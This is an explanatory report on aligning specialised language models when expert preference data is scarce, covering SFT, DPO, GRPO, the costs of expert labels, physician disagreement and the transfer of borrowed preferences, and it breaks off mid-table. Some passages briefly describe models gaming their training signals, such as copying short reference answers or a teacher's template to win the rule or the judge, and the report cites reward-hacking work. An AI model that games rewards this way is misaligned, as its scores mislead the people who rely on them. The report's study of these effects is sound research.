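# Aligning specialised language models when expert preference data is scarce

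## What data does it take to align a specialised language model?

A large language model is a computer program that has learned from a large amount of text to predict what comes next, which lets it write answers to questions. A specialised, or domain-specific, language model is one that developers have adapted to a single field, such as medicine, law, finance or engineering. Ling, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Specialization as the Key to Make Large Language Models Disruptive*, define this adaptation in terms of the field's data, knowledge, objectives and constraints. Developers can do part of the work without altering the model, for instance by letting it look up documents. Training, which does alter the model, requires data.

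Aligning a model means training it to behave as people want. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues aimed for helpful, honest and harmless models in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the OpenAI paper that set the pattern for later work. A specialised model should also meet its field's standard of a good answer. In medicine, that standard includes balancing definitive advice with admitting the limits of one's knowledge, according to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025). The model should also keep its general safety behaviour, such as refusing to help someone commit a poisoning, because it could satisfy the cardiologists who test it and still have lost that behaviour.

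A specialised field often has written standards. *PolicyAlign* (2026) points out that in medicine, law and finance, policies, guidelines and regulations tend to come first, while good training data may be missing or expensive to collect. Someone still has to turn these documents into answers, comparisons or scores before they become training data in the usual sense.

For example, a patient might ask a model, "I take warfarin and I have a headache. Can I take ibuprofen?" Warfarin slows blood clotting, and ibuprofen, a common painkiller, adds to the risk of bleeding. The model produces two candidate answers.

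- **Answer A:** "Don't take ibuprofen with warfarin unless your doctor has approved it, because the two together make bleeding more likely. Paracetamol is usually the safer choice. Ask your pharmacist what dose is right for you."
- **Answer B:** "Ibuprofen usually works well for a headache. Take it with food, keep to the dose on the packet, and get urgent help if the pain is sudden and severe."

A pharmacist would reject B, though someone with no medical training may think it the more careful reply because it mentions food, dosage and an emergency. The pharmacist's judgement is an expert label, which is a judgement or written answer from a person qualified in the field.

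### Pretraining, and more of it on the field's texts

Pretraining adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of general text from the tokens before it. Nobody has to label the text, because the next token is the right answer. *A Survey on Large Language Models with some Insights on their Capabilities* (2025) notes that some developers pretrain a model on specialised text from the start. Others adapt an existing general model.

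A developer can start from a base model, which has only been pretrained, or an instruction-tuned model, which has also learned to answer requests. Instruction-tuned models have usually had safety training too, which teaches them to refuse harmful requests and behave cautiously. Szep, Rueckert and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-tuning Large Language Models with Limited Data*, recommend starting from the instruction-tuned model when examples are few, though adapting it could weaken its safety behaviour.

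The next stage, which is optional, is a second phase of pretraining on text from the target field. Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Don't Stop Pretraining*, using the same next-token exercise or a similar one. The text can be anything written in the field. *Constructing Synthetic Instruction Datasets for Improving Reasoning in Domain-Specific LLMs* (2026) describes a Japanese financial model, for which public web text was filtered for financial content and quality. In medicine, *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Ren, Fan and colleagues, 2026) describes one model trained on biomedical literature and clinical data, and another trained on 3.5 million patient records. No expert has to judge any of this text, but it can be hard to obtain because many of the best sources are the private property of the organisations that hold them.

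Developers often skip this stage, with some reason. Extra pretraining does not always help, and can even make a model worse at predicting the field's own text (*When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, 2026). It can also make the model forget general knowledge, which is why some developers mix general text back in. It also trains the model to continue text, when the patient with the headache needs an answer. A base model that has read every paper on warfarin may well have learned the danger of taking ibuprofen with it, but may still continue the patient's message with a second patient's message, because that is what follows on a web forum.

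### Instruction data

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) teaches a model to answer by imitation. The developer collects instruction data, that is, requests paired with answers, and trains the model to make each given answer more probable. For the example, the instruction data consist of the patient's message and answer A. Answer B does not appear. If x stands for the request and π(A | x) for the probability that the model gives to the whole of answer A after reading x, then the loss, the quantity that training pushes down, is

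−log π(A | x)

where log is the natural logarithm. The loss falls towards zero as the model comes to regard A as the obvious thing to write. Most developers count only the tokens of the answer in this sum and leave out those of the request.

Ren and colleagues treat training answers that medical experts wrote or verified as the gold standard, and give Google's Med-PaLM models as an example. Experts are expensive, so distillation is more common in their survey. In distillation, a stronger model, the teacher, writes the answers, and the developer trains another model, the student, on them. These answers are a form of synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model wrote in whole or in part.

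Developers also combine data from different sources. *Data-Centric Post-Training for Financial Reasoning* (2026) uses 44,652 examples of long reasoning taken from an existing collection, 4,475 distilled examples, and 329,828 synthetic examples built around a knowledge graph (a network of linked facts). The synthetic examples make up about seven eighths of the total.

### Preference pairs

A model trained only to imitate A has no information that B is a bad answer, and B has much in common with answers that are sound for other patients. Preference training, the last of the usual training stages, can supply that information. *SaulLM-54B & SaulLM-141B* (2024), which covers two models for legal work, describes specialising every stage from further pretraining to preference training.

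The data here are preference pairs, each made up of a request, two answers, and a record of which answer is better. In the example, the request is the patient's message, the answers are A and B, and the record shows that the pharmacist chose A. The pharmacist did not have to write anything, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization* that comparisons are often easier to collect than written answers.

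Who makes the comparison matters a great deal. Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to hire 40 contractors. Their data covered about 13,000 requests for SFT and 33,000 for comparisons, and they acknowledged that the resulting model followed the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers. That may be good enough for a general assistant, but contractors with no clinical training could easily have picked B.

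As a rough guide, Szep and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more ranked pairs for training with a separate reward model, and 10,000 or more for direct methods (both explained below). The first figure is not directly comparable with the 33,000 requests in the OpenAI work, because one request can produce several pairs. A labeller who ranks four answers to a request, for example, produces six.

Where no expert has compared the answers, a developer can use a pseudo-label, which is a preference supplied by a model or a rule. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) use a rule that treats the teacher model's answer as better than the one already in the dataset.

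### From a choice to a number

A preference pair records a choice, whereas training needs something to calculate with. The usual bridge is the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every answer has a hidden score, its reward, and that an answer wins more often the further its reward lies ahead:

P(A preferred to B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here P is a probability, x is the request, and r(x, A) and r(x, B) are the rewards of answers A and B. σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1.1 gives about 75%, and a difference of 2.2 gives about 90%. Only the difference matters, so rewards of 2.0 and 0.9 give the same probability as rewards of 12.0 and 10.9.

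The 75% can be read as three in four pharmacists choosing A. But a single pair records only one vote, not how much better A is. A pair in which the worse answer could kill the patient looks the same in the data as one in which it is a little wordy.

A reward model is a second model that learns to estimate r. Developers often make it from a copy of the SFT model, with an added layer that outputs one number in place of text. They train it on a set D of preference pairs by reducing

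Loss(r) = − average over D of log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) )

where A now stands for the preferred answer in each pair and B for the other. If the reward model gives A 2.0 and B 0.9, the loss on that pair is about 0.29. Had the pharmacist chosen B, the same two numbers would have cost 1.39. Training therefore moves the rewards of each pair into the order that the labels record, and confident mistakes cost the most.

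The developer then trains the language model with reinforcement learning. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the language model close to its starting point. Without it, the model could drift towards answers unlike any in the preference data, where the reward model's scores are less reliable.

### Direct preference optimisation

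Rafailov and colleagues found a way to train on the pairs with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), starts from the same goal of high reward with a penalty for drift. For any reward r, one can write down the model that achieves this goal best:

π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

In this formula y is any answer, π is the model in training, and π₀ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood beforehand, normally after SFT. The number β sets the strength of the penalty, and Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

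r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Nobody can calculate Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over all possible answers. It depends on the request alone, however, so it is the same for A and for B, and it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula takes their difference. What remains is the DPO loss:

Loss(π) = − average over D of log σ( β log( π(A | x) / π₀(A | x) ) − β log( π(B | x) / π₀(B | x) ) )

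Each fraction measures how much more probable an answer has become since training began. At the start both fractions equal 1, so their logarithms are 0 and the loss is 0.69, the same as for a 50/50 guess. The loss falls as A becomes more probable relative to B than it was in the frozen copy. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the most weight.

A small β lets the model move far from where it started. With β at 0.1, the model reaches the 75% of the earlier example only when the odds of A against B have grown about 60,000-fold. If the two answers have fifty tokens each, this takes a change of only about a tenth in each token's probability, because the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

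DPO needs the same pairs as a reward model does. It saves computation and does nothing about the supply of experts.

### Rubric scores and GRPO

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for scoring a single answer. Professional standards can supply the criteria. A short rubric for the patient's request might look like this, with weights invented for the example.

| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
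|---|---|---|---|
| Advises against adding ibuprofen to warfarin without a doctor's approval | +5 | yes | no |
| Gives bleeding as the reason | +3 | yes | no |
| Suggests a safer painkiller | +2 | yes | no |
| Names a sign that needs urgent help | +4 | no | yes |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −6 | no | yes |

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) scores answers from 0 to 1. Ignoring the signs of the weights, an answer earns the weight of each desirable criterion it meets and each undesirable one it avoids, and the formula divides this total by the sum of all the weights, here 20. Answer A earns 5 + 3 + 2 + 6 = 16, a score of 0.80. Answer B earns 4, a score of 0.20. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gets the same arithmetic by phrasing each pitfall as something to avoid. The rubric also records that A, though the better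 answer, fails to tell the patient when a headache is an emergency, a detail the preference pair lost.

In both studies, the yes-or-no decisions come from an LLM judge, a language model that developers use to score or compare answers. An expert may have written the criteria, but no expert reads each answer.

Scores of this kind suit group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. The model writes a group of answers to one request (64 in that paper), and a reward model or other scorer rates each one. Training subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the spread of the scores. It then makes above-average answers more probable and below-average ones less probable, with limits on the size of each step and on drift from a reference model. If four answers to the patient score 0.80, 0.60,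 0.40 and 0.20, the average is 0.50, so training reinforces the first two and discourages the others. If all four score 0.80, the model learns nothing from the request, even if they all omit the same warning.

GRPO uses the group average to estimate what score to expect. Proximal policy optimisation, an older algorithm, needs an extra model for this, often about as large as the one in training. GRPO requires a scorer and a set of requests, which patients can supply, but no example answers or new comparisons. All the medical judgement has to come from the scorer.

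## Why are expert labels scarce in specialised fields?

Text from a specialised field is usually much easier to get than judgements about it. In *Building Domain-Specific Small Language Models via Guided Data Generation*, Kumar, Amin and colleagues describe a small model they built at Hitachi to help mechanics diagnose car faults. For further pretraining, they collected about 403 million tokens from 706,971 web pages. For instruction data, they had GPT-4o write about 20,000 examples and added 52,000 from a general collection. For DPO, they used UltraFeedback, a general set of preference pairs, and said they planned to build an automotive one.

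The finished model correctly answered 45.3% of 876 multiple-choice car repair questions, compared with 36.5% for a general model of the same size. But the test mostly measures knowledge, which a model can learn from web pages, and it can't measure whether an experienced mechanic would follow the model's advice.

Text can also be scarce, partly because companies keep it private. Kumar and colleagues describe industrial data as scattered and inconsistently documented, and they note that technicians rarely write down the experience needed to find a fault or plan a repair. Web searches cannot find this unwritten knowledge, so someone with the experience has to judge whether an answer is right.

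### Few qualified people, at professional rates

Experts have other work that pays well. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish report on what doctors and lawyers earn by training AI, cites a physician who said the hourly pay matched his pay as a doctor. He works through Mercor, a company that recruits experts for AI laboratories. According to the report, Mercor advertises hourly rates of $110 to $250 for physicians, $60 to $180 for finance experts and $60 to $150 for lawyers. The average AI trainer across all fields earns $31 an hour.

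Hourly pay in other advertisements varies widely. Mercor's *Healthcare & Clinical Experts* page offers $50 to $180, and its *Medical Expert* listing, for a six-week project, offers physicians $130 to $150. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that recruiters offered civil rights attorneys $400 and software engineers up to $120. Some of these figures are upper limits, and Mercor says its average contracted rate across all its experts is $90.

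Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, claims that demand from the laboratories is three to four times what his company can supply, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. The size of the supply is also unclear. Dagens PS, citing Foody, reports a network of over 100,000 doctors, lawyers, engineers and researchers, while Mercor advertises more than five million experts. Neither figure measures how many specialists in a given field, such as cardiology, are available at a given time.

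Experts who are paid for labels may not use their own judgement. Mercor requires its contractors to install time-tracking software, partly because it has caught some of them using AI to critique the AI, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

### What 5,000 pairs would cost

If a developer wants 5,000 medical preference pairs and two physicians each spend six minutes judging every pair, the work takes 1,000 hours. At $140 an hour, the middle of the range in Mercor's listing, the physicians would cost $140,000. The same hours would cost $31,000 at the general average of $31 an hour, and $400,000 for attorneys at $400 an hour. These totals exclude recruitment, checking and the platform's fee.

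An expense of $140,000 would be minor for a large laboratory but might be significant for a university group. The cost also depends on the training method. Szep and colleagues suggest roughly 100,000 pairs for training with a separate reward model, which would take 20,000 hours and cost $2.8 million on the same assumptions.

Written answers cost far more than comparisons. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* describes a project that paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer expert questions for OpenAI. Each question took about two hours, so an answer cost about $200, compared with $14 for a six-minute judgement by a physician.

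The best evidence on whether six minutes is realistic comes from MedArena, a website where clinicians put their own questions to two randomly chosen models, compare the answers without knowing which model wrote which, and vote for one, a tie or neither. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu et al., 2026) reports that clinicians spent an average of 2.5 minutes on a pair. The median was 55 seconds, but the slowest tenth took more than five and a half minutes. At the average pace, the 5,000 pairs would take about 417 hours and cost about $58,000.

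Paid labelling would probably be slower than voting on MedArena, because a MedArena user already knows the case behind the question, whereas a hired physician has to read it first. Votes cast in under a minute may also miss errors. Wu and colleagues warn that clinicians may prefer a persuasive but wrong answer, and they found that bold text made an answer more likely to win.

By 1 November 2025, after about eight months, MedArena had collected 1,571 preferences across 12 commercial models from 357 clinicians, an average of between four and five each. The site verifies the credentials of American clinicians but not those of clinicians from other countries. About a third of the questions asked for medical knowledge or evidence of the kind that exams test. Another third concerned treatment and guidelines, and about a fifth described a case and asked for a diagnosis or the next step. The rest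 included requests to explain an illness to a patient or draft an appeal to an insurer. In about 20% of conversations, the clinician replied to the models before voting and so had more to read.

Only 153 votes came with a written reason. About a third of these reasons concerned depth and detail, and about a fifth concerned accuracy. Readers therefore can't tell from a vote without a reason whether the clinician was judging the medical content or the writing.

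### Experts disagree

If three in four pharmacists would choose answer A in the warfarin example, a single pharmacist will choose B a quarter of the time. Taking the majority of three independent votes lowers that to about 16% but costs three times as much.

HealthBench, a test of how well models answer health questions, offers a large measurement of how often physicians disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) re-analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 of the 262 physicians who worked on the test. For each judgement, a physician read a conversation and a model's answer, then decided whether the answer met a criterion. The judgements cover 34 criteria and 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer checked against one criterion. Most cases had two judges.

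The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. HealthBench, using a different calculation, reports agreement of between 55% and 75%. Even the lower disagreement rate of 22.5% is less reassuring than it looks, because 77% of all the judgements were "yes". Two people who each said "yes" at random 77% of the time would agree on about 65% of cases.

Excluding outlying physicians would barely reduce the disagreement. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven such physicians, the rate of disagreement fell by 0.06 percentage points. Differences in how strict each physician was explained only 2.4% of the variation in the judgements, and the choice of criterion explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% came from the individual case and how each physician read it.

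Clearer, more complete requests might reduce disagreement a little. The odds of experts disagreeing were about two and a half times as high when a request was ambiguous or left out needed facts, though this accounted for only about 3% of the variation. Surprisingly, the odds were no higher in cases where medicine has no settled answer.

Physicians mostly agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but split on borderline ones. This is partly because the study measured an answer's quality from the same votes. The pattern is still a problem for preference data, because developers most need expert judgment when two answers are close in quality.

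Expert disagreement is older than language models. Borgohain and Mariathas cite research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed 75.3% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time on borderline abnormal cells. In trials of psychiatry's diagnostic manual, agreement on major depression scored 0.28, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

In *LiveClin* (2026), another medical test, one physician labelled each question and a second inspected it, sending any discrepancy back to the first until they reached consensus. The physicians settled 91.4% of 1,407 cases in the first round. This figure measures how quickly two physicians can settle on one answer, so it doesn't necessarily contradict HealthBench's, which comes from separate votes. Reaching consensus may well give a cleaner label, but it takes more of both physicians' time.

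Using a third physician to break ties would add about 113 hours and $16,000 to the budget above, assuming physicians disagree on 1,125 of the 5,000 pairs, the same rate as in HealthBench's cases.

### Real cases are often confidential

The most useful requests come from real work, and outsiders are often not allowed to see them. MedArena asks clinicians to leave out protected health information because the public services that run the models do not comply with HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this prevents them from testing models on complex cases with a complete patient record.

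Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) point out in *RLTHF* that privacy and security rules can also prevent a company that fine-tunes models for clients from seeing all of a client's data, so only the client's own experts can see everything. Instead of hiring outside cardiologists, a hospital in this position has to rely on the few on its staff, who also have patients to treat.

Competition can make expert labels scarce in finance. Foody argued in a talk covered by *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* that banks such as Goldman Sachs do not want to hand over data that would let a model automate their business. AI labs therefore hire people who used to work at such firms. This gives the labs a former banker's judgement, but not the bank's real files.

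Mercor also offers to help businesses sell data from their own work, with software that masks more than 60 kinds of sensitive identifier. Masking easily removes a patient's name, but it works less well when the diagnosis is so unusual that the case alone identifies the patient.

### Standards change, and some cases hardly ever come up

Expert labels can become wrong when professional standards change. One MedArena clinician explained a vote by pointing to a 2024 guideline that set a new threshold for starting bicarbonate supplements. A pair labelled before that update could mark the outdated answer as better, and DPO would then train the model towards it. Some standards last a decade, as another clinician's question about how the 2021 guidelines for diagnosing a nerve disorder differ from those of 2010 suggests. These single examples don't show how quickly a whole dataset goes out of date,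 but they do mean that experts have to keep checking old labels.

Random sampling finds few rare cases for experts to label. If one request in 10,000 concerns a certain disease, a random sample of 5,000 requests has about a 61% chance of containing none. Collecting 50 examples this way would take around half a million requests.

Developers can instead pay experts to invent difficult cases. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's experts routinely write clinical cases and legal questions hard enough to make the model fail, then correct its answer. This avoids the sampling problem, but writing the cases takes time and requires the right specialist. MedArena's 357 clinicians came from 106 subspecialties, an average of just over three per subspecialty. Of the 239 physicians who checked *LiveClin*, 63 worked in general internal medicine or geriatrics, three were endocrinologists and two were burn surgeons.

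### How much expert data is there?

Collections of expert labels are not always small. The OpenAI work by Ouyang and colleagues, described earlier, is a useful comparison because its labellers were general contractors.

| Collection | Who judged | What they produced |
|---|---|---|
| Ouyang and colleagues (general) | 40 contractors | rankings of answers to about 33,000 requests |
| MedArena | 357 clinicians | 1,571 votes between two answers |
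| HealthBench, the part re-analysed | 186 physicians | 60,896 yes-or-no judgements |
| LiveClin | 239 physicians | 1,407 checked cases |

The table can't be used to rank the collections by usefulness because their units differ. HealthBench's 60,896 judgements record whether an answer met a criterion, not which of two answers is better, and training on them would make HealthBench unreliable as a test. MedArena's votes do compare answers, but there are fewer than the 10,000 pairs that Szep and colleagues suggest for direct methods. A larger set of 26,804 clinician preferences exceeds that number, so medical preferences can be collected in quantity.

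The budget above is also small compared with the market for expert work. Mercor says it pays out more than $4 million a day. At its average rate of $90 an hour, that buys about 44,000 hours of work, so the budget's 1,000 hours are about 2% of what the company buys in a day. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) reports that Mercor raised $750 million in November 2026. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* (2026) reports that Foody claimed gross sales at a rate of $3 billion a year in the same month.

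These are the company's own figures, and they cover testing as well as training. Even so, the largest laboratories can buy a great deal of expert judgement. The shortage affects everyone else, such as a hospital that adapts an open model and gains nothing from labels a laboratory has bought and kept private. Money also does little to solve the problems of confidential files and disagreement among physicians, which rich laboratories face too.

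Experts in law, finance and engineering have built substantial test sets. Mercor lists one from the legal AI company Harvey, with 1,749 tasks written by attorneys across 24 practice areas, and others for accounting and physical engineering. Coverage is uneven across fields. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* maps 29 public tests and counts an occupation as covered if at least one of its tasks has five or more test questions. By that measure, the tests cover 5 of 7 legal occupations, 33 of 48 in business and finance, 19 of 56 in architecture and engineering, and only 12 of 89 among healthcare practitioners, even though medicine has the most research on expert labels. A developer can use Harvey's test to find that a model's memo falls short, but the test does not include two memos and a lawyer's choice between them.

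## Can preferences be borrowed from another field?

Preference pairs are easy to find outside the professions. One public set holds 92,000 human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, and UltraFeedback, which Hitachi used for its car-repair model, covers general requests. A developer who can't get lawyers to compare memos could train on sets like these, hoping that "helpful" and "safe" mean much the same thing in every field. Researchers call the field that has labels the source domain and the field where the model will work the target domain.

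It is partly reasonable to hope that preferences carry over between fields, since an answer that ignores the question is bad in both cardiology and cooking. But *GEM* (2025) describes medical preferences as putting more weight than general ones on caution, guidelines and being easy on the patient. *Multidimensional Rubric-oriented Reward Model Learning via Geometric Projection Reference Constraints* (2025), which proposes a medical alternative to ordinary reward models, argues that a single score can't capture accuracy, safety, compliance and empathy when their importance changes from case to case. In the warfarin example, general labellers may well prefer answer B, and a model trained on their choices would learn to make the same mistake.

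Developers who try borrowed preference data may learn little about whether it helps. Kumar and colleagues trained DiagnosticSLM, a car-repair model, with DPO on UltraFeedback. This took 144 GPU-hours, more than either further pretraining (118) or SFT (47). Accuracy on their 876 multiple-choice questions rose from 44.41% to 45.32%. They credit preference training with the gain, but it amounts to eight questions and could easily be chance.

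### Three transfers

A better test is to train a model on one field's preferences and then judge its answers in another. Karouzos and colleagues did this with two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, which had no earlier preference training that could have skewed the results.

| Task | Source domain, with preference pairs | Target domain, without them |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising | Reddit posts | news articles |
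| Answering questions | a Reddit forum on engineering | a Reddit forum on cooking |
| Refusing harmful requests | cybercrime | violence and physical harm |

They compared six training methods. SFT, DPO, GRPO and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) appeared earlier in this report. The other two are KTO, which learns from single answers marked good or bad, and ORPO, which trains the model to imitate the better answer and makes the worse one less likely.

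For summaries and questions, a small OpenAI model, GPT-5-nano, compared each answer with one written by a person. The win rate is the percentage of comparisons that the trained model won. For harmful requests, the safety score is the percentage of answers that OpenAI's moderation tool did not flag. The gap is the source score minus the target score.

These are the win rates for Llama-3.1-8B on summaries when all the training data came from Reddit:

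| Training | Reddit posts | News | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.97 | 15.96 | 29.01 |
| SFT | 59.57 | 36.07 | 23.50 |
| SFT, then DPO | 89.87 | 58.09 | 31.78 |
| SFT, then PPO | 44.30 | 59.69 | −15.39 |
| SFT, then GRPO | 62.57 | 58.78 | 3.79 |

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that DPO makes a model specialise too much in the source domain, while GRPO avoids this. Their explanation is that DPO trains repeatedly on the same fixed pairs and reinforces whatever distinguishes the preferred answer from the rejected one, including habits specific to Reddit, whereas GRPO trains on fresh answers from the current model.

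However, the gap is a poor guide for a developer who only cares about news. DPO, PPO and GRPO finished within two points of one another on news, and DPO's gap is large mostly because it did so well on Reddit. All three beat SFT alone by more than 20 points, so the Reddit preferences did help on news. But SFT on the news articles' own human-written summaries, with no preference data, reached 54.90%, so the borrowed preferences helped only slightly more than ordinary examples from the target field.

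Using both kinds of data helped if the training stages were in the right order. SFT on news followed by DPO on Reddit gave 56.82% on news. Adding a round of SFT on Reddit between the two stages raised the figure to 65.56%.

### Engineers' preferences in the kitchen

The gaps between engineering and cooking were small for every method, and Karouzos and colleagues suggest that signs of helpfulness carry over more easily than style does. But the gaps may be small because the training added little that could be lost in the transfer. Llama-3.1-8B won 61.37% of the cooking comparisons before any training and 61.45% after SFT and DPO on engineering.

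The judge may also have missed differences in style. When asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey, the model trained on engineering answers wrote at length about fat running off the pan, smoke and oven fires, whereas a cook would probably have mentioned gravy. The researchers therefore reran the comparisons, instructing GPT-5-nano to look for a professional cook's manner and to penalise engineering jargon. The model's win rate fell by 3.83 points.

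They read the drop as a sign of engineering habits, but a model trained by SFT on real answers from the cooking forum also lost 3.49 points under the same instructions. The stricter judge may simply have required more polished answers than Reddit users write.

### Cybercrime and violence

Karouzos and colleagues also conclude that learning to refuse cybercrime requests does not teach a model to refuse violent ones. After SFT and GRPO on cybercrime, Llama-3.1-8B gave safe answers to only 39.50% of violent requests. But it had hardly learned to refuse cybercrime requests either, giving safe answers to only 43.90% of them. The little it learned did carry over, since its score rose by 5.5 points on cybercrime and 6.6 on violence compared with the untrained model.

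KTO gives more direct evidence that refusals can transfer. When it was applied to OLMo-3-7B without SFT first, the model rose from 35.94% to 74.52% on cybercrime and from 48.22% to 76.49% on violence. The researchers suggest that marking each answer good or bad may have helped. The original pairs record only which of two answers is safer, and the safer answer can still help a would-be hacker.

### Letting a teacher win every comparison

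Karouzos and colleagues got much higher scores by creating pseudo-labels in the target domain. A larger teacher model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, wrote three answers to each target request. Using a fixed rule, the researchers labelled each of these answers as better than the one already in the dataset (for news, the human-written summary), without comparing the two. SFT used only the teacher's answers, while DPO used the pairs.

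The win rate on news rose to 83.37% with SFT and to 78.50% with DPO. On cooking, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate rose from about 60% to between 72% and 76%. The model's safety score on violent requests exceeded 95% with every method except PPO.

These gains seem to come mostly from imitating the teacher. On news, a model that only copied the teacher's answers did better than one that also trained on the preferences. DPO did more harm to OLMo-3-7B's refusals, cutting its safety score on violence from 95.64% to 63.14%. The teacher also had instructions to decline dangerous requests and suggest safe alternatives, so the student was learning a policy that someone had already written. The safety score doesn't measure excessive caution, because a model that refused everything would score 100%.

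The researchers tested the rule by giving GPT-5-nano 200 pairs from each of the news and cooking sets. It preferred the teacher's answer in 96.5% of the news pairs and 97.5% of the cooking pairs. But GPT-5-nano was also the judge in the main experiment, so training a student to write like the teacher was bound to raise the student's scores, whether or not a journalist or a cook would agree with them.

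### Is it the teacher or the field?

A strong teacher might improve a student's writing in any field, which would make the target requests unnecessary. To test this, Karouzos and colleagues had the same teacher write pseudo-labels for the Reddit posts and measured the effect on news. Their results for SFT and for human-written summaries make a small table of win rates on news.

| Training data | Human-written summaries | Teacher's summaries |
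|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts | 36.07 | 44.15 |
| News articles | 54.90 | 83.37 |

The teacher's summaries of Reddit posts added about 8 points, and switching the teacher to news added another 39. DPO showed the same pattern, with gains of about 5 and 16 points. The researchers conclude that most of the benefit comes from having data in the right field.

The teacher appears more important than that in the bottom row, because replacing journalists' summaries of the same articles with the teacher's added 28 points. The best result required both the right field and the teacher, at least according to a judge that nearly always preferred the teacher's writing.

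The amount of synthetic data mattered much less. With 10% of it, SFT, KTO and ORPO did slightly better on news than with all of it, and DPO lost about 1.4 points. This is encouraging for anyone paying to run a large teacher model, but a tenth of the 287,000 news articles is still about 29,000, and a hospital department may not have that many suitable questions.

### One template for unrelated articles

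The improvement came with a loss of variety. For each of 500 news articles, the researchers had Llama-3.1-8B write 16 summaries and measured how much their meanings differed, with 0 meaning no difference. The score was 0.46 after SFT on Reddit and 0.24 after DPO was added. With pseudo-labels, it fell to 0.07 or 0.08 for SFT, DPO, KTO and ORPO. GRPO scored 0.25 and still won about 80% of comparisons on news, so it may be the better choice where variety matters.

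Consistent answers to the same request are often welcome. A patient who asks twice about ibuprofen and warfarin should get the same advice both times. It is more worrying that different requests began to get the same kind of answer. Summaries of articles about food fads, a Greek island and video technology in football all opened with "The article discusses", went on to what the author described or advised, and often ended with a recommendation. This template appeared in about 10% of the pseudo-labelled model's summaries and about 0.2% of those by people or by the Reddit-trained model. The teacher used it 10.5% of the time, so the student had copied the template at almost the same rate.

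The judge's scores did not reflect this because the judge scored one fluent summary at a time. Human readers who compare answers one by one could also miss it.

Karouzos and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5-nano, against human volunteers on 60 answer pairs from each forum. Its choices matched those of individual volunteers 62% to 80% of the time, while the volunteers agreed with one another 69% of the time on engineering and 77% on cooking. The volunteers needed no knowledge of either subject, so the check supports using GPT-5-nano only in place of an ordinary reader. None of the three transfers involved professional work, all the text was in English, and both models were small.

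Developers of models that answer questions about medical images often treat the reference answer as better than the model's own, which saves the cost of an expert comparison. *Analyzing and Improving Fine-grained Preference Optimization in Medical LVLMs* (2026) describes a problem with this rule. Reference answers in medicine tend to be short, and DPO taught the model to copy their length without improving its medical accuracy. The training metrics still looked good because the model got better at telling preferred answers from rejected ones. When a rule always favours answers from one source, whichever source that is, the model can satisfy the rule by learning to recognise who wrote the answer.

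### Making two fields look alike

In *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models*, Wu and Choudhury (2025) use human preferences from a source domain to train a reward model, and try to make it ignore the differences between that domain and the target. Their method, DIAL, needs preference pairs from the source domain but only unlabelled requests and answers from the target.

A language model turns each request and answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text. DIAL adds two small components that read it. One outputs the reward r, as in an ordinary reward model. The other, called the critic, outputs a number d that should differ as much as possible between the two fields. Training combines two losses:

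Loss = − average over source pairs of log σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ) + W

W = average of d over source texts − average of d over target texts

The first part of the loss trains the model to rank the source pairs correctly. In the second part, the critic adjusts d to maximise W, while the language model adjusts its embeddings to minimise it. A limit on how sharply d can change keeps W from growing indefinitely, and the largest W possible under that limit is the Wasserstein distance, the least movement needed to turn one field's collection of embeddings into the other's. If training succeeds, the critic can no longer distinguish the two fields' embeddings, and the reward component has to rely on features the fields share.

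Wu and Choudhury support this with a bound:

error on target ≤ error on source + (K/2) × distance between the fields

K limits how quickly the reward can change from one text to a similar one. The proof measures both errors against a single true reward function, which assumes that the two fields value the same things. That assumption is in doubt for engineers and cooks, and for patients and cardiologists.

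The tests used Gemma-2b, a small Google model. The table compares DIAL with two reward models, one trained only on source pairs and the other on real target pairs. The first three rows give accuracy in picking the preferred answer (guessing scores 0.5), and the last row gives the correlation with human essay marks.

| Transfer | Source pairs only | DIAL | Target pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
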